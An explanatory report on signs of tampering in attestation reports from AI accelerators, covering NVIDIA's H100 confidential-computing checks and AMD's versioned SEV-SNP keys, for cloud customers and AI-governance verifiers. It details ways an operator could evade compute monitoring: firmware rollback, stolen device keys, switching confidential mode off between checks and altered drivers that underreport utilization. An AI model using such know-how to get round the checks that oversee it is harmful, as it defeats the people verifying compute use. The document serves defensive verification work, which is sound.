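# Signs of Tampering in the Attested Reports of AI Accelerators

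## What an accelerator's report says and who signs it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) or something similar. Each accelerator runs its own firmware, the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies. The firmware controls which memory a program can reach, what the performance counters count and whether the debugging ports are open. Somebody who changes the firmware can change all of these, and the chip may look much the same from the outside.

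Remote attestation is the usual answer to this problem. The accelerator produces an attestation report, a statement about its own state signed with a key held inside the device. A remote party, the verifier, checks the report and decides whether to accept it. Cloud customers can use attestation to check whether a rented machine is genuine before they send it confidential data, and AI governance researchers have proposed that regulators, or even rival states, use it to check how large clusters are used. Both groups need to know how tampering would change a report and how much of that change a careful attacker could hide.

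### From power-on to verdict

A report starts with what happens when the device boots. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of the field, gives the example of a device with start-up code in read-only memory, a bootloader and an operating-system kernel. The read-only code runs first and measures the bootloader before starting it. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that comes out completely different if even one bit of the input changes. The bootloader then measures the kernel before starting it. Each stage is measured before it runs because malicious code that is already running could interfere with its own measurement. For the same reason, no stage may alter the record about itself, so the earlier stage either signs that record or stores it where the later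 stage can't reach it.

Engineers call this measured boot. Many devices keep the record as a running hash in a register that starts at a fixed value $R_0$. When the device measures component $c_i$, it computes

$$R_i = H(R_{i-1} \parallel H(c_i))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\parallel$ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing, and only a restart returns it to $R_0$. Firmware that loads late can therefore add to the chain and cannot erase what came before it. A change to any component alters every later value of $R$, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different set of components that arrives at the same final value.

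The chain has a weak point at its start because nothing measures the read-only code. Components like this are the root of trust. The device produces no evidence about them, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, that firmware is in effect measuring firmware, so malicious code at the start of the chain could hide itself. To find it, an inspector might have to strip a chip layer by layer and scan the memory that holds the first-stage bootloader. They still expect attestation to catch cruder changes.

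Measured boot only keeps a record. A companion feature, secure boot, stops the chip from running firmware that lacks an approved signature. Both depend on the same root of trust.

The chip signs the record before sending it out. Each device has a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the public key. NVIDIA, for example, fuses keys into its H100 GPU during manufacturing, according to a RAND report cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The certificate lets a verifier confirm that a signature came from a genuine device of that make. The verifier also needs a list of the machines it meant to check, because the certificate alone doesn't show that the device is one of them.

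A signature also doesn't show when the device made it. An operator could save a clean report on Monday, change the firmware on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the device includes it in the data it signs. A matching nonce proves that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the number. But as Birkholz and colleagues note, the device may have generated the values long before it signed them, and a boot measurement is as old as the last boot. Timestamps would be the alternative, but in many protected environments the only available clock is outside the protected part.

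The verifier then checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with reference values, which the manufacturer says a healthy device should report. NVIDIA's reports contain a long list of these measurements. The simplest comparison is for equality, but Birkholz and colleagues also allow for ranges, sets of acceptable values, and checks of one claim against another. This last kind is the most interesting for anyone looking for tampering. For example, a device might report that it has been running for two hours and that its count of restarts is the same as last week's. Each value is ordinary on its own, but they cannot both be right.

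A verdict also has to have consequences. Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many of the standards in this area, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier does nothing for security if nobody looks at its results, so it needs privileges that it can grant or withhold. But the group also warns that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, raise a similar concern about false alerts in clusters of thousands of chips. A sign of tampering is much less useful if healthy chips show it too. Even if each chip raised only one false alarm every ten years, an invented rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day.

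### Firmware, silicon and surroundings

An attacker can change the firmware without physical access to the chip's interior. Measured boot handles this case best, because the altered code produces a measurement that matches no reference value. To get around it, the attacker can reinstall an older, genuine version with a known security hole, whose measurement was once a correct reference value. Or the attacker can leave the stored firmware alone and exploit a bug in it while it runs. The boot measurements then stay correct, but anything the running firmware adds to the report afterwards, such as counters, error logs and status flags, is doubtful. Ansari expects companies that want to dodge licensing costs or reporting duties to work mostly at the firmware level.

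An attacker with laboratory access to the silicon can do much more. They can inject faults by disturbing the voltage or clock at a chosen moment so that the chip computes wrongly, for instance while it is checking a signature. They can also infer a secret key from small variations in power draw while the chip uses the key. Ansari thinks that well-resourced groups outside government could do both with commercially available tools. Opening the package to probe the circuits, or rewiring them with a focused ion beam, takes the kind of failure-analysis laboratory that a state can command. No part of a report is safe from this sort of attacker, because the root of trust and the device key are inside the silicon. Any traces are more likely to be found outside the report, for example if the chip crashed repeatedly, disappeared for a week or came back with marks on its package.

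Some attacks leave the chip unchanged and instead tamper with the server's software, the sensors on the board or the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers may find weaknesses at a chip's interfaces without altering the chip, and mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre work. The firmware measurements and the signature remain correct in these attacks, but the host software can still discard a report, delay it or forward the verifier's request to a different, untouched accelerator. It can also invent any figure that it passes on itself. Tampering with a sensor is subtler, because the chip may read the false value and sign it as normal. Tampering with the power supply belongs in this category when it is used to falsify a reading, and with laboratory attacks when it is used to glitch the chip.

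### Signed by the chip or passed on by the server

Whether a verifier can trust a piece of data therefore depends largely on how it arrives. Device-signed data carry the chip's signature, while host-reported data pass through server software that the operator controls. That may be harmless in ordinary cloud computing, where the operator has good reason to want accurate monitoring. But if the verifier is a regulator and the operator is under suspicion, the operator can edit the host-reported data.

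The device signs the boot measurements and the nonce. Telemetry, the recurring readings of power, temperature, utilization and errors, typically comes through the host. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and power consumption, but considers them the weakest basis for monitoring an adversary because they are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging. This is Ansari's own assessment, but it is hard to think of an argument against it.

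Encrypting the connection does not make host-reported data more trustworthy. Birkholz and colleagues allow unsigned evidence to be sent over a protected channel only if the key protecting the channel belongs to the environment that took the measurements. A secure connection from the operator's server does not meet that condition, and it protects the data from everyone except the operator. They say that unsigned evidence always carries significant risk, even when the condition is met.

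A signature establishes where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. For example, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in many servers, takes no measurements itself and signs the values that other components send it. The reliability of a signed number therefore depends on how it was produced. A hash computed by read-only code is hard to falsify without attacking the silicon. A counter kept by updatable firmware is only as reliable as that firmware, and a temperature from a sensor on the board is only as reliable as the sensor and its wire.

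Host-reported data can still be useful, because an attacker who falsifies them has to keep them consistent with the signed data and with any record the operator does not control, such as readings from an electricity meter outside the server.

### What a clean report is worth

A signed report can be trusted only if the device key is secret. An attacker who holds the key can sign any content, including the expected firmware measurements and the right nonce, and can do it on a laptop while the accelerator does something else. O'Gara and colleagues give this as one reason to protect chips against tampering, since an adversary could copy a private key and use it to report false information.

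An attacker may be able to get the key without the chip. Some manufacturers generate keys outside the device and copy them in. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the key then has to exist unencrypted somewhere in the factory, with protection that can range from a secure enclave to locked doors. Generating the key on the chip lessens the problem, but the factory must still make sure that it certifies the right public key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues more generally that attestation moves the need for trust to the vendor's endorsements, the verifier's independence and the handling of keys, rather than removing it.

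It is possible to say roughly how much this costs. Let $k$ be the probability that somebody who tampered with a chip also holds its key and uses it to send clean reports. A tampered chip then appears clean, every time, with probability at least $k$, and a healthy chip appears clean with probability at most 1. By Bayes' rule, for any number $n$ of clean reports,

$$\text{odds of tampering after } n \text{ clean reports} \;\geq\; k \times \text{odds before}.$$

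If $k$ is one in ten, clean reports can reduce the odds of tampering by a factor of ten at most, however many there are. Repetition helps against an attacker who might slip up, but not against one who has the key. A failed report suggests a fault, an error by the verifier or a less capable attacker, because an attacker with the key would have no reason to send one.

### Why governance proposals want detection

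Tamper-proof accelerators do not seem close. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure "tamper-proof" if it puts tampering beyond the means of every relevant attacker, and "tamper-evident" if tampering remains possible but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, treats a tamper-resistant GPU module as something still to be built, and describes the accelerator at its core as substantially harder to protect than existing simple cryptographic devices. Existing protections also have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Manufacturers typically cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

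So the proposals require less. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for international AI agreements, from security features in the chips, through external network taps and sensors, to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. For the layer inside the chips, they require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, by which they mean impractical to disable or undermine discreetly. They count switching off an optional secure boot as tampering. They also want random inspections unless the chips are tamper-proof as well.

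Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what states do with nuclear material. A state could still attack its own chips, but the attack should leave evidence that somebody can find later. A state laboratory can probe or rewire individual chips, but doing so to thousands would be economically implausible, so Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture. This argument is persuasive for attacks that have to be repeated on each chip. It is less persuasive if laboratory work on one chip uncovers a flaw in boot code that all the others share, since attackers might then be able to compromise the rest using software alone.

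There is also the time between reports. A chip could boot approved firmware for the check and something else afterwards. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that the firmware stayed in place:

- a firmware update that makes secure boot infeasible to switch off
- a hardware counter that can only increase, and does so on every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware
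- attestation requests at random times, with little time allowed for the answer
- sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, that show continuous operation

Each of these design options has gaps. Random requests may not work with a cluster that its owner keeps off every outside network, and a meter shows that a chip drew power but not which firmware it ran. The meter's advantage is that the device key doesn't help an attacker falsify it. An attacker with that key could fake the evidence for any of the other three options, because a verifier learns about them through the chip's signature.

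## NVIDIA's GPU attestation and firmware hashes that do not match

Some NVIDIA GPUs produce signed reports when they run in confidential computing mode, which NVIDIA introduced with its Hopper generation, including the H100 and H200. The mode is for customers who rent a GPU and don't want the cloud operator to see their data. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts, and the GPU becomes an extension of that machine.

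NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its GPUs' confidential computing mode works. Much of the public detail comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University that also circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. They intercepted the traffic between the driver and an H100, read the open-source parts of the code and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They assume an attacker who controls the host server and can replace the GPU's firmware or unplug the card, but doesn't open the package to probe the chip.

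### One check, from nonce to verdict

The verifier normally runs inside the confidential VM. It picks a nonce and requests a report from the driver, which forwards the request to the GPU. The GPU returns a measurement message in Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) format, a standard that server components use to authenticate one another. NVIDIA uses this message as the attestation report.

The verifier needs five certificates to check the signature. The GPU supplies one for its identity key and one for the attestation key that signs the reports. The driver supplies the other three, ending with NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier discards the driver's copy and uses its own. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

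According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret fused into the chip and measurements of certain firmware. Modifying that firmware should therefore change the key, so the modified version should not be able to sign with the original key. The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. Some of these details are still uncertain, because in an earlier version of the study the key depended on measurements of security fuses, and NVIDIA's talks and patents differ on which of the GPU's internal processors performs the attestation.

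The report contains 64 measurement records, each with an index number and a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the start-up firmware stored on the card). The verifier uses these versions to fetch two reference manifests, which are signed files of reference values, from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. It checks each manifest's format, signature and certificates, and confirms that the two don't both give values for the same index.

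Then it compares the record at each index with the values that the manifests allow. The GPU fails if any record falls outside those values. If everything passes, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. Census Labs, a security company, tried attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100s, and found that the core steps worked as expected.

The check depends heavily on NVIDIA, even when somebody else runs it. Intel offers a verifier that customers can install locally, but it gets manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA's service. This is convenient for cloud customers, but a government that doesn't trust an American company to decide which firmware is valid would need another source of reference values.

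### What the verifier returns

The verifier turns its results into a list of claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines six for the check as a whole in version 3.0: the format version, issuer, subject, nonce, overall result and a digest of the detailed claims. There are 31 more for each GPU, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Subject | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 6 | Readable; signature valid; nonce matches; certificate chain status; firmware identifier matches the certificate; warning about a certificate on hold |
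| The reference manifests | 13 | For the driver and the VBIOS separately: file fetched, format valid, certificate chain status, signature valid, version matches, measurements readable. For both together: no index in conflict |
| The comparison | 1 | Measurements match or fail |
| Security settings | 2 | Secure boot on or off; debug facilities on or off |
| The GPU and its software | 7 | Hardware model; unique identifier; firmware manufacturer; driver version; VBIOS version; architecture check; connections to NVIDIA's switches (optional) |
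| The claims themselves | 2 | Issuer; nonce |

Thirteen of the 31 claims concern NVIDIA's paperwork rather than the GPU. Only the comparison result, the secure boot setting and the debug setting usefully describe the GPU's condition. The claims include no reset count, clock or power reading, so a verifier can't use them to compare a GPU's running time with its number of resets.

The raw report has 64 hashes where the claims have a single result, but nobody can turn a hash back into the settings that produced it. It isn't clear whether the report also contains a reset counter or a clock. Gu and colleagues say the separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions and mention no counters, though they don't list every field.

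The GPU claims do not include a reset counter, which seems to be a design choice and not a limit of the message format. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the records of the company's ConnectX-9 network card, which uses the same standard as the GPU. The card reports its firmware versions and security version numbers in readable form, and one record shows whether anybody has applied a debug token since the last reset.

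In version 1.0, the claims from NVIDIA's remote service listed the indexes that failed, with their reported and expected values. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 omit these details, so somebody who receives only the newer claims can see that the comparison failed but can't tell whether one record changed or all of them.

A regulator would do better to ask for the raw report and repeat the comparison. A second reason to do this is that the GPU signs the report, but the verifier generates the claims. If the operator runs the verifier, the claims are host-reported, even if the GPU's signature on the report is valid.

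### What the records cover

Even knowing which index failed may not help much, because NVIDIA's GPU manifests use generic names such as Measurement_1. Users have asked the company for a list that matches the numbers to components. NVIDIA publishes such a list for the ConnectX-9, with a description of every record in use. A similar list for GPUs would let a verifier distinguish a changed firmware image from a changed setting, and it seems unlikely to reveal anything that a well-equipped attacker couldn't work out.

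The names of the manifests are also misleading. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that attestation still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The "driver" measurements refer to that firmware, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

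The user concluded that the CPU's attestation of the confidential VM has to cover the driver. This is because the driver holds the keys that protect data moving to and from the GPU. Host software also typically reads the GPU's counters through the driver, so an operator could alter the driver to report lower utilization and still pass GPU attestation, because the GPU's firmware would be unchanged.

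### A repaired memory channel

The best-documented false alarm involves the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which the processor reaches through separate channels. On certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently disable a faulty channel by blowing fuses, tiny elements in the chip that can change state only once. The GPU then keeps working, and the customer doesn't have to return it.

The GPU measures its fuses, so a repaired GPU reports a different value from an unrepaired one. Drivers before r550.127.05 did not accept the new value, and attestation failed with a measurement mismatch. In an advisory, NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and explains that these failures are not a security vulnerability. It also suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams.

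The hardware had changed, so the measurement was correct and the mistake was in the reference values. NVIDIA avoids such alarms with the ConnectX-9 by leaving hardware configuration out of the comparison. The card reports two hashes of its hardware configuration, but the reference manifest contains neither. Legitimate differences between cards therefore raise no alarm, but a verifier that relies on the manifest alone would also miss an illegitimate change. That seems a serious drawback for a regulator, because an attacker can't reverse a blown fuse.

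A dishonest operator could also use the advisory to excuse a mismatch on an old driver. The verifier can easily test this excuse by having the operator install r550.127.05 or later and then checking again. A GPU whose only problem was the repair should now pass, so a repeated failure needs another explanation.

The test can destroy evidence, because a new driver brings new firmware for the GPU. If somebody had tampered with the old driver-loaded firmware, the upgrade would remove the tampering along with the mismatch. The verifier should save the failing report before the upgrade and note which indexes failed. If the same indexes fail on other GPUs that NVIDIA's diagnostics have repaired, the excuse is probably true.

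### The mismatch at index 9

A second case is harder to explain. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot*, issue 132 in NVIDIA's public nvtrust repository, lripoll96 reported that H100s in Intel-based confidential VMs on Google Cloud kept failing at index 9. The failures came after reboots, including manual ones and ones Google initiated, and only a full stop and start of the VM cleared them.

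If the same GPU was present before and after the full restart, a memory repair can't be the cause, because blown fuses are permanent and the mismatch would have remained. A more likely cause is a setting or leftover state that survives a VM reboot but not a full restart. Tampering can't be excluded, but someone would have had to make the mismatch appear after reboots and disappear after each full restart, for no obvious benefit.

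However, the GPU may have been a different one after the restart. A cloud service can restart a stopped machine on a different server, with a different GPU attached. In that case the restart didn't fix anything, and the first GPU might fail for the next customer. The claims include a unique identifier for each GPU, so investigators should check whether it changed after the restart before deciding that a mismatch that went away was harmless.

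The missing labels make the report hard to interpret. It would be worrying if index 9 contained a hash of a firmware image, but only a nuisance if it contained a hash of a temporary setting. On the ConnectX-9, index 9 is a firmware security version number, but there is no reason to assume the GPU uses the same order.

### What a mismatch proves

A valid report with a mismatch shows that at least one record differed from its allowed values, but not why. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists incorrect settings, an altered device, altered software and harmful activity as possible causes.

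Modified firmware is the most serious of these and probably one of the rarest. Secure boot covers the H100's internal processors one after another, and on boards with a separate security controller, both the controller and the first processor's own read-only code check the signature on that processor's firmware. An attacker who causes a mismatch this way must therefore have defeated a signature check but failed to falsify the measurement. This is possible because a bug in the signature check doesn't necessarily give control over the code that takes the measurements.

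An older firmware version that NVIDIA signed passes the signature check and matches its own manifest, at least until NVIDIA revokes that manifest.

When a firmware version is unknown, the verifier has nothing to compare with the report, so it can't find a mismatch. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective buyer pointed to an H200 VBIOS version for which the company's service had no manifest, although it had one for what looked like a newer version. Such a GPU may be healthy. NVIDIA publishes a *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* of supported combinations and tells customers not to use versions for which the lookup keeps failing. A regulator would need to be equally strict, because if a missing manifest counted as a pass, an operator could avoid the comparison by staying on an unlisted version.

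Faults cover everything else, from a corrupted report to a lost connection. The claims distinguish many of these faults from a true mismatch. For instance, a damaged report should fail to parse or fail the signature check. For a true mismatch, NVIDIA's guide recommends resetting the GPU, reloading the driver and running the check again. If the check still fails, the user should stop using the device and report it to the machine's owner.

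This advice is sensible for a cloud customer but poor for a regulator who suspects the owner, because the reset may erase a modification that existed only in the GPU's memory. It would be better to save the failing report, request a second one without a reset, and only then reset the GPU. If the mismatch disappears after the reset, it could have been a fault or a temporary modification. If it remains, that suggests the cause is something stored, such as a blown fuse, a persistent setting or altered firmware in flash memory.

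How much suspicion a mismatch deserves also depends on how often harmless ones occur. Let $t$ be the share of GPUs whose firmware somebody has modified, $d$ the probability that such a GPU shows a mismatch, and $f$ the share of untouched GPUs that show one anyway. Then

$$P(\text{modified} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{t\,d}{t\,d + (1-t)\,f}.$$

Suppose one GPU in 10,000 has modified firmware and always shows a mismatch, while one healthy GPU in 200 shows a mismatch because it has a repaired memory channel and an old driver. At these invented rates, only about 2% of mismatches would come from modified firmware. If new drivers reduced the harmless rate to one in 100,000, that share would rise to about 91%, even with the same rate of tampering. Eliminating false alarms such as those from memory repairs is therefore worth considerable effort.

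A verifier can rule out more false alarms by comparing each GPU's report with its earlier ones. Updates and repairs explain most legitimate changes, and both should leave a maintenance record. The verifier can also check the attestation key. If the GPU derives it only from a fixed secret and firmware measurements, the key should change whenever that firmware changes and at no other time. A new key with unchanged hashes would be strange enough to justify a visit.

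### What can change after a match

A match covers only what the GPU measured. The modified kernel module passed because it was outside the measurements, and the customer's workload is outside them too. In *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a forum user asks whether a report could identify the process, container or model that a GPU was running at a given time. None of the version 3.0 claims identify these, so a report with matching measurements cannot show whether the GPU was training a permitted model or a forbidden one.

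It also matters when the GPU took the measurements. NVIDIA calls the values in the report "runtime measurements" to distinguish them from the reference values in the manifests. The term doesn't necessarily mean that the GPU hashes its firmware again for every request. If the GPU doesn't, the hashes date from when it last loaded its firmware.

An attacker who exploits the running firmware would then leave every hash correct. The GPU's main control processor accepts commands from the driver, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types. A bug in how the processor handles any one of them could, in principle, let an attacker run code on it.

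Hashing the firmware again at each request would catch only some of these attacks. An attacker can often change how a program behaves without changing its instructions, by altering data such as a setting or the address of the next function. That data changes constantly in normal operation, so it has no single reference value.

Gu and colleagues also found a weakness that an attacker can exploit without taking over the firmware. The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the control processor, but leaves much of the command queue's bookkeeping data in plain text, in memory that the host can reach. An attacker on the host can reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers that mark the next command, and every firmware hash stays the same. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the bookkeeping data as well.

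The simplest way to change a GPU after its report matches is to turn off confidential computing, which requires no security flaw. The setting takes effect when the GPU next resets. In ordinary mode, the host's administrators can freely read and change the GPU's control registers, while in confidential mode a firewall hides nearly all of them. When Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in confidential mode, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. An operator could pass a check in confidential mode, run the GPU in ordinary mode for a few hours, and switch back before the next check. The second report would also match, and without a reset count its claims would not show that the mode had changed.

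A customer inside the confidential VM would probably notice a GPU reset. The driver and the GPU agree on session keys when the GPU starts, and the GPU deletes them on a reset, which would break the encrypted connection. A regulator who receives only occasional reports has no such connection to monitor. Keeping an encrypted session open between checks would provide some evidence that the GPU had not been reset, provided that the regulator, and not the operator, controlled the software at the other end.

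Random checks help in a different way. Suppose they arrive at unpredictable times, every $T$ hours on average, and the operator can't switch a GPU back quickly enough to answer. The probability that $u$ hours in ordinary mode escape every check is

$$P(\text{no check arrives}) = e^{-u/T}.$$

If a GPU is checked once a day on average, running it in ordinary mode for six hours would go undetected 78% of the time. Doing so every day for a month would go undetected about once in 1,800 attempts. A check during those hours would return no valid report, rather than a mismatched hash, and the operator could blame maintenance or a network fault. A service that checks a whole fleet every day therefore has to record the checks that return no valid report.

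## AMD's versioned keys and the return of old firmware

A firmware update can fix a security flaw, but it doesn't invalidate the manufacturer's signature on the version it replaces. In a downgrade, or rollback, an operator reinstalls that older version, and secure boot accepts it despite the flaws that researchers have found since its release.

Manufacturers distinguish old firmware from new with a security version number, which they raise when a release fixes a security flaw. Several releases can share a number if none of them fixes anything serious. A chip can reject firmware whose number is too low, or it can include the number in its report and let the verifier decide whether to accept the firmware.

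The best-documented example is AMD's EPYC line of server CPUs. They matter to accelerators because a GPU in confidential computing mode depends on a virtual machine that the CPU protects. AMD has also published far more about its attestation than NVIDIA has.

### One key for the life of the chip

AMD's confidential VMs use Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). A small separate processor on the same chip, called the secure processor, manages the encryption keys and proves to customers that the protection is on. In the first EPYC generation, code-named Naples, this proof relied on an endorsement key that the chip derived from a secret in its fuses.

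Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, found a flaw in how the secure processor's operating system checked signatures. AMD released a patched version, but Naples chips would still load the unpatched one. The researchers used the unpatched version to run their own code on the secure processor and copied the endorsement keys of three CPUs. As proof, they signed their paper's title with the extracted keys, and anyone could check the signatures against AMD's certificates.

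The endorsement key did not depend on the firmware version. An operator could therefore downgrade a CPU's firmware once, copy the key, reinstall the patched firmware and forge proofs for as long as AMD's certificate for that CPU remained valid. The operator could produce the forgeries on any machine, even one without SEV. Customers could require a minimum version of SEV's programming interface, but the firmware enforced that requirement, so modified firmware could report any version.

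Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the key partly from the firmware version, so that each version would have its own key. AMD uses a design of this kind in SEV-SNP, the successor to SEV, introduced with the third EPYC generation, Milan.

### A separate key for each version

Suppose a chip's firmware has had three security versions, and the fuses contain a secret $K_3$. The secrets for the two older versions come from hashing it:

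$$K_2 = H(K_3), \qquad K_1 = H(K_2)$$

At power-on, the chip's read-only boot code finds the version number of the firmware it is about to start. For version 2, it calculates $K_2$, passes it to the firmware and blocks access to $K_3$. Version 2 can calculate $K_1$ by hashing $K_2$. To get $K_3$, it would have to find an input whose hash is $K_2$, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. If a flaw in version 1 leaks $K_1$, upgrading to version 2 gives the chip a secret that the attacker doesn't have.

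The real chain is longer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that Milan's version numbers run from 0 to 255, so that the secret for version $v$ is

$$S_v = H^{255-v}(S_{255}),$$

which means hashing the root secret $255-v$ times. Version 24, for instance, needs 231 hashes. The chip repeats the process for each layer of updatable code: the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode, which is low-level code that controls how the CPU carries out instructions. Each layer has its own version number, and its chain starts from the secret that the layer before it passed on.

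AMD lets new firmware calculate the secrets of older versions so that customers don't lose data they encrypted before an update. As a side effect, a chip can sign a report as an older firmware version than the one it runs, but never as a newer one.

To check a report, the verifier needs AMD's certificate for that chip and that exact combination of version numbers. AMD generates these certificates on request, according to its *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). A report that lists version 3 but is signed with version 2's key fails the check.

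The verifier must still set a minimum version, because somebody who has stolen version 1's key can forge an entire version 1 report.

### Current, committed and reported versions

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) distinguishes three versions:

| Version | Meaning | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The firmware that is running | The operator loads different firmware |
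| Committed | The lowest version that a live update can return to | The operator commits an update |
| Reported | The version whose key signs the report | The operator can set it to the current version or a lower one |

The committed version lets operators try an update before making it permanent. In AMD's example, a server starts with firmware 1.51.1 and the operator loads 1.51.21 without a restart. The operator can then either commit to 1.51.21 or go back, but only to 1.51.1. Committing rules out going back and raises the reported version to match, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation. The chip blocks any attempt to load firmware below the committed security version and returns an error code to the operator's own software, so a regulator would not normally see it.

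The reported version lets the operator keep signing with the old key for a while after an update, because customers may not yet have the certificates for the new one. A low reported version therefore doesn't prove that the chip is running old firmware. The report lists the current version in a separate field, and if that is also low, the firmware is old.

AMD packs the version numbers of separate components into a single 64-bit value, with microcode in the highest position. A verifier has to compare each component separately, because if it compared the whole values as ordinary integers, it would accept a report with slightly newer microcode and a much older bootloader as an upgrade. The microcode number covers the whole processor, because AMD uses the lowest version on any core.

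Committing does not stop every downgrade. Shen and Qin point out that Milan's boot code has no rollback protection, so an operator can write an old image to the server's flash memory and restart. The old firmware will run, but it can't calculate the newer version's key. Versioned keys therefore provide tamper evidence, because anyone who requests a report while the old firmware is running can detect the downgrade.

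### The microcode flaw of 2025

In a February 2025 bulletin, AMD disclosed that its processors did not properly verify the signatures on microcode updates. Google researchers had found the flaw, which came from an insecure hash function (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with administrator rights on the host could load malicious microcode and break the protection of a confidential virtual machine. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* lists five generations of AMD's Zen processors as affected.

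This was worse than a downgrade, because the attacker could load code that AMD had never released. AMD issued new microcode to close the hole and, for Milan and the following generation, Genoa, new SEV firmware with a higher security version number. The remedy still depends on version numbers, since a verifier can confirm the fix by checking that the SEV firmware's number is at least 24 on Milan or 23 on Genoa. A report with the number 23 is therefore acceptable from Genoa but a warning sign from Milan.

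A low number could still have had an innocent explanation for months. Operators had to update the BIOS, the server's start-up software, and restart before a report could show the fix. AMD delivered the fix for Milan and Genoa in December 2024, but was aiming to deliver it for Turin, its newest generation, in April 2025. Server manufacturers then had to release BIOS updates, and Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3019, February 2025* (2025) lists the BIOS version with the fix separately for each motherboard generation. Two servers in the same rack could easily have received the fix weeks apart.

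For Naples and its successor Rome, AMD listed only new microcode. Neither generation supports SEV-SNP, so neither has a versioned key that a remote verifier could use to confirm the microcode is installed.

### The root secret

Versioned keys also fail if an attacker gets the secret at the top of the chain. In 2021, researchers gave their own firmware the highest possible version number and used fault injection to get it past the signature check, which gave them the key at the top of the chain. The attack worked on chips up to the Milan generation but required physical access to the server.

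Shen and Qin have since recovered Milan's root secret using software alone. They combined a flaw in the read-only boot code, which AMD had briefly disclosed in 2021, with a weakness in the chip's fuse protection. Anyone with the root secret can calculate every key derived from it, including keys for versions that AMD has not released yet. A strict minimum version doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker can sign a report for whichever version the verifier requires.

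AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This is not very reassuring, since versioned keys are supposed to keep new firmware trustworthy after attackers have broken the old, and AMD can't patch the boot code in chips it has already sold. The researchers have also published working code, so a verifier can't assume that only a few experts could repeat the attack. A regulator who suspects the operator should probably treat reports from Milan machines as no better than host-reported data.

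One defence against false version numbers is to derive the key from a hash of the firmware instead, as NVIDIA's H100 appears to do. Shen and Qin note two drawbacks, that new firmware could no longer calculate old keys and that separate releases could no longer share a key. Using a hash also wouldn't help a chip whose root secret had leaked.

### Why manufacturers are slow to blow fuses

To reject old firmware, a chip needs a minimum version number that nobody can lower. Many chips store this number in anti-rollback fuses. In the simplest method, the minimum version is the number of blown fuses. If three of eight fuses are blown, the chip rejects firmware below version 3, and blowing another raises the minimum to 4.

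Each increase in the minimum firmware version blows one fuse, so eight fuses allow only eight increases. An eight-digit binary number has 256 possible values, but a binary counter would not work because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two blown fuses. Designers may also store several copies of each bit in case a fuse fails, which takes more fuses. A manufacturer that blew one fuse every three months would use up a set of eight in two years. After that, it couldn't raise the minimum again, and attackers could reinstall any later version that had a flaw.

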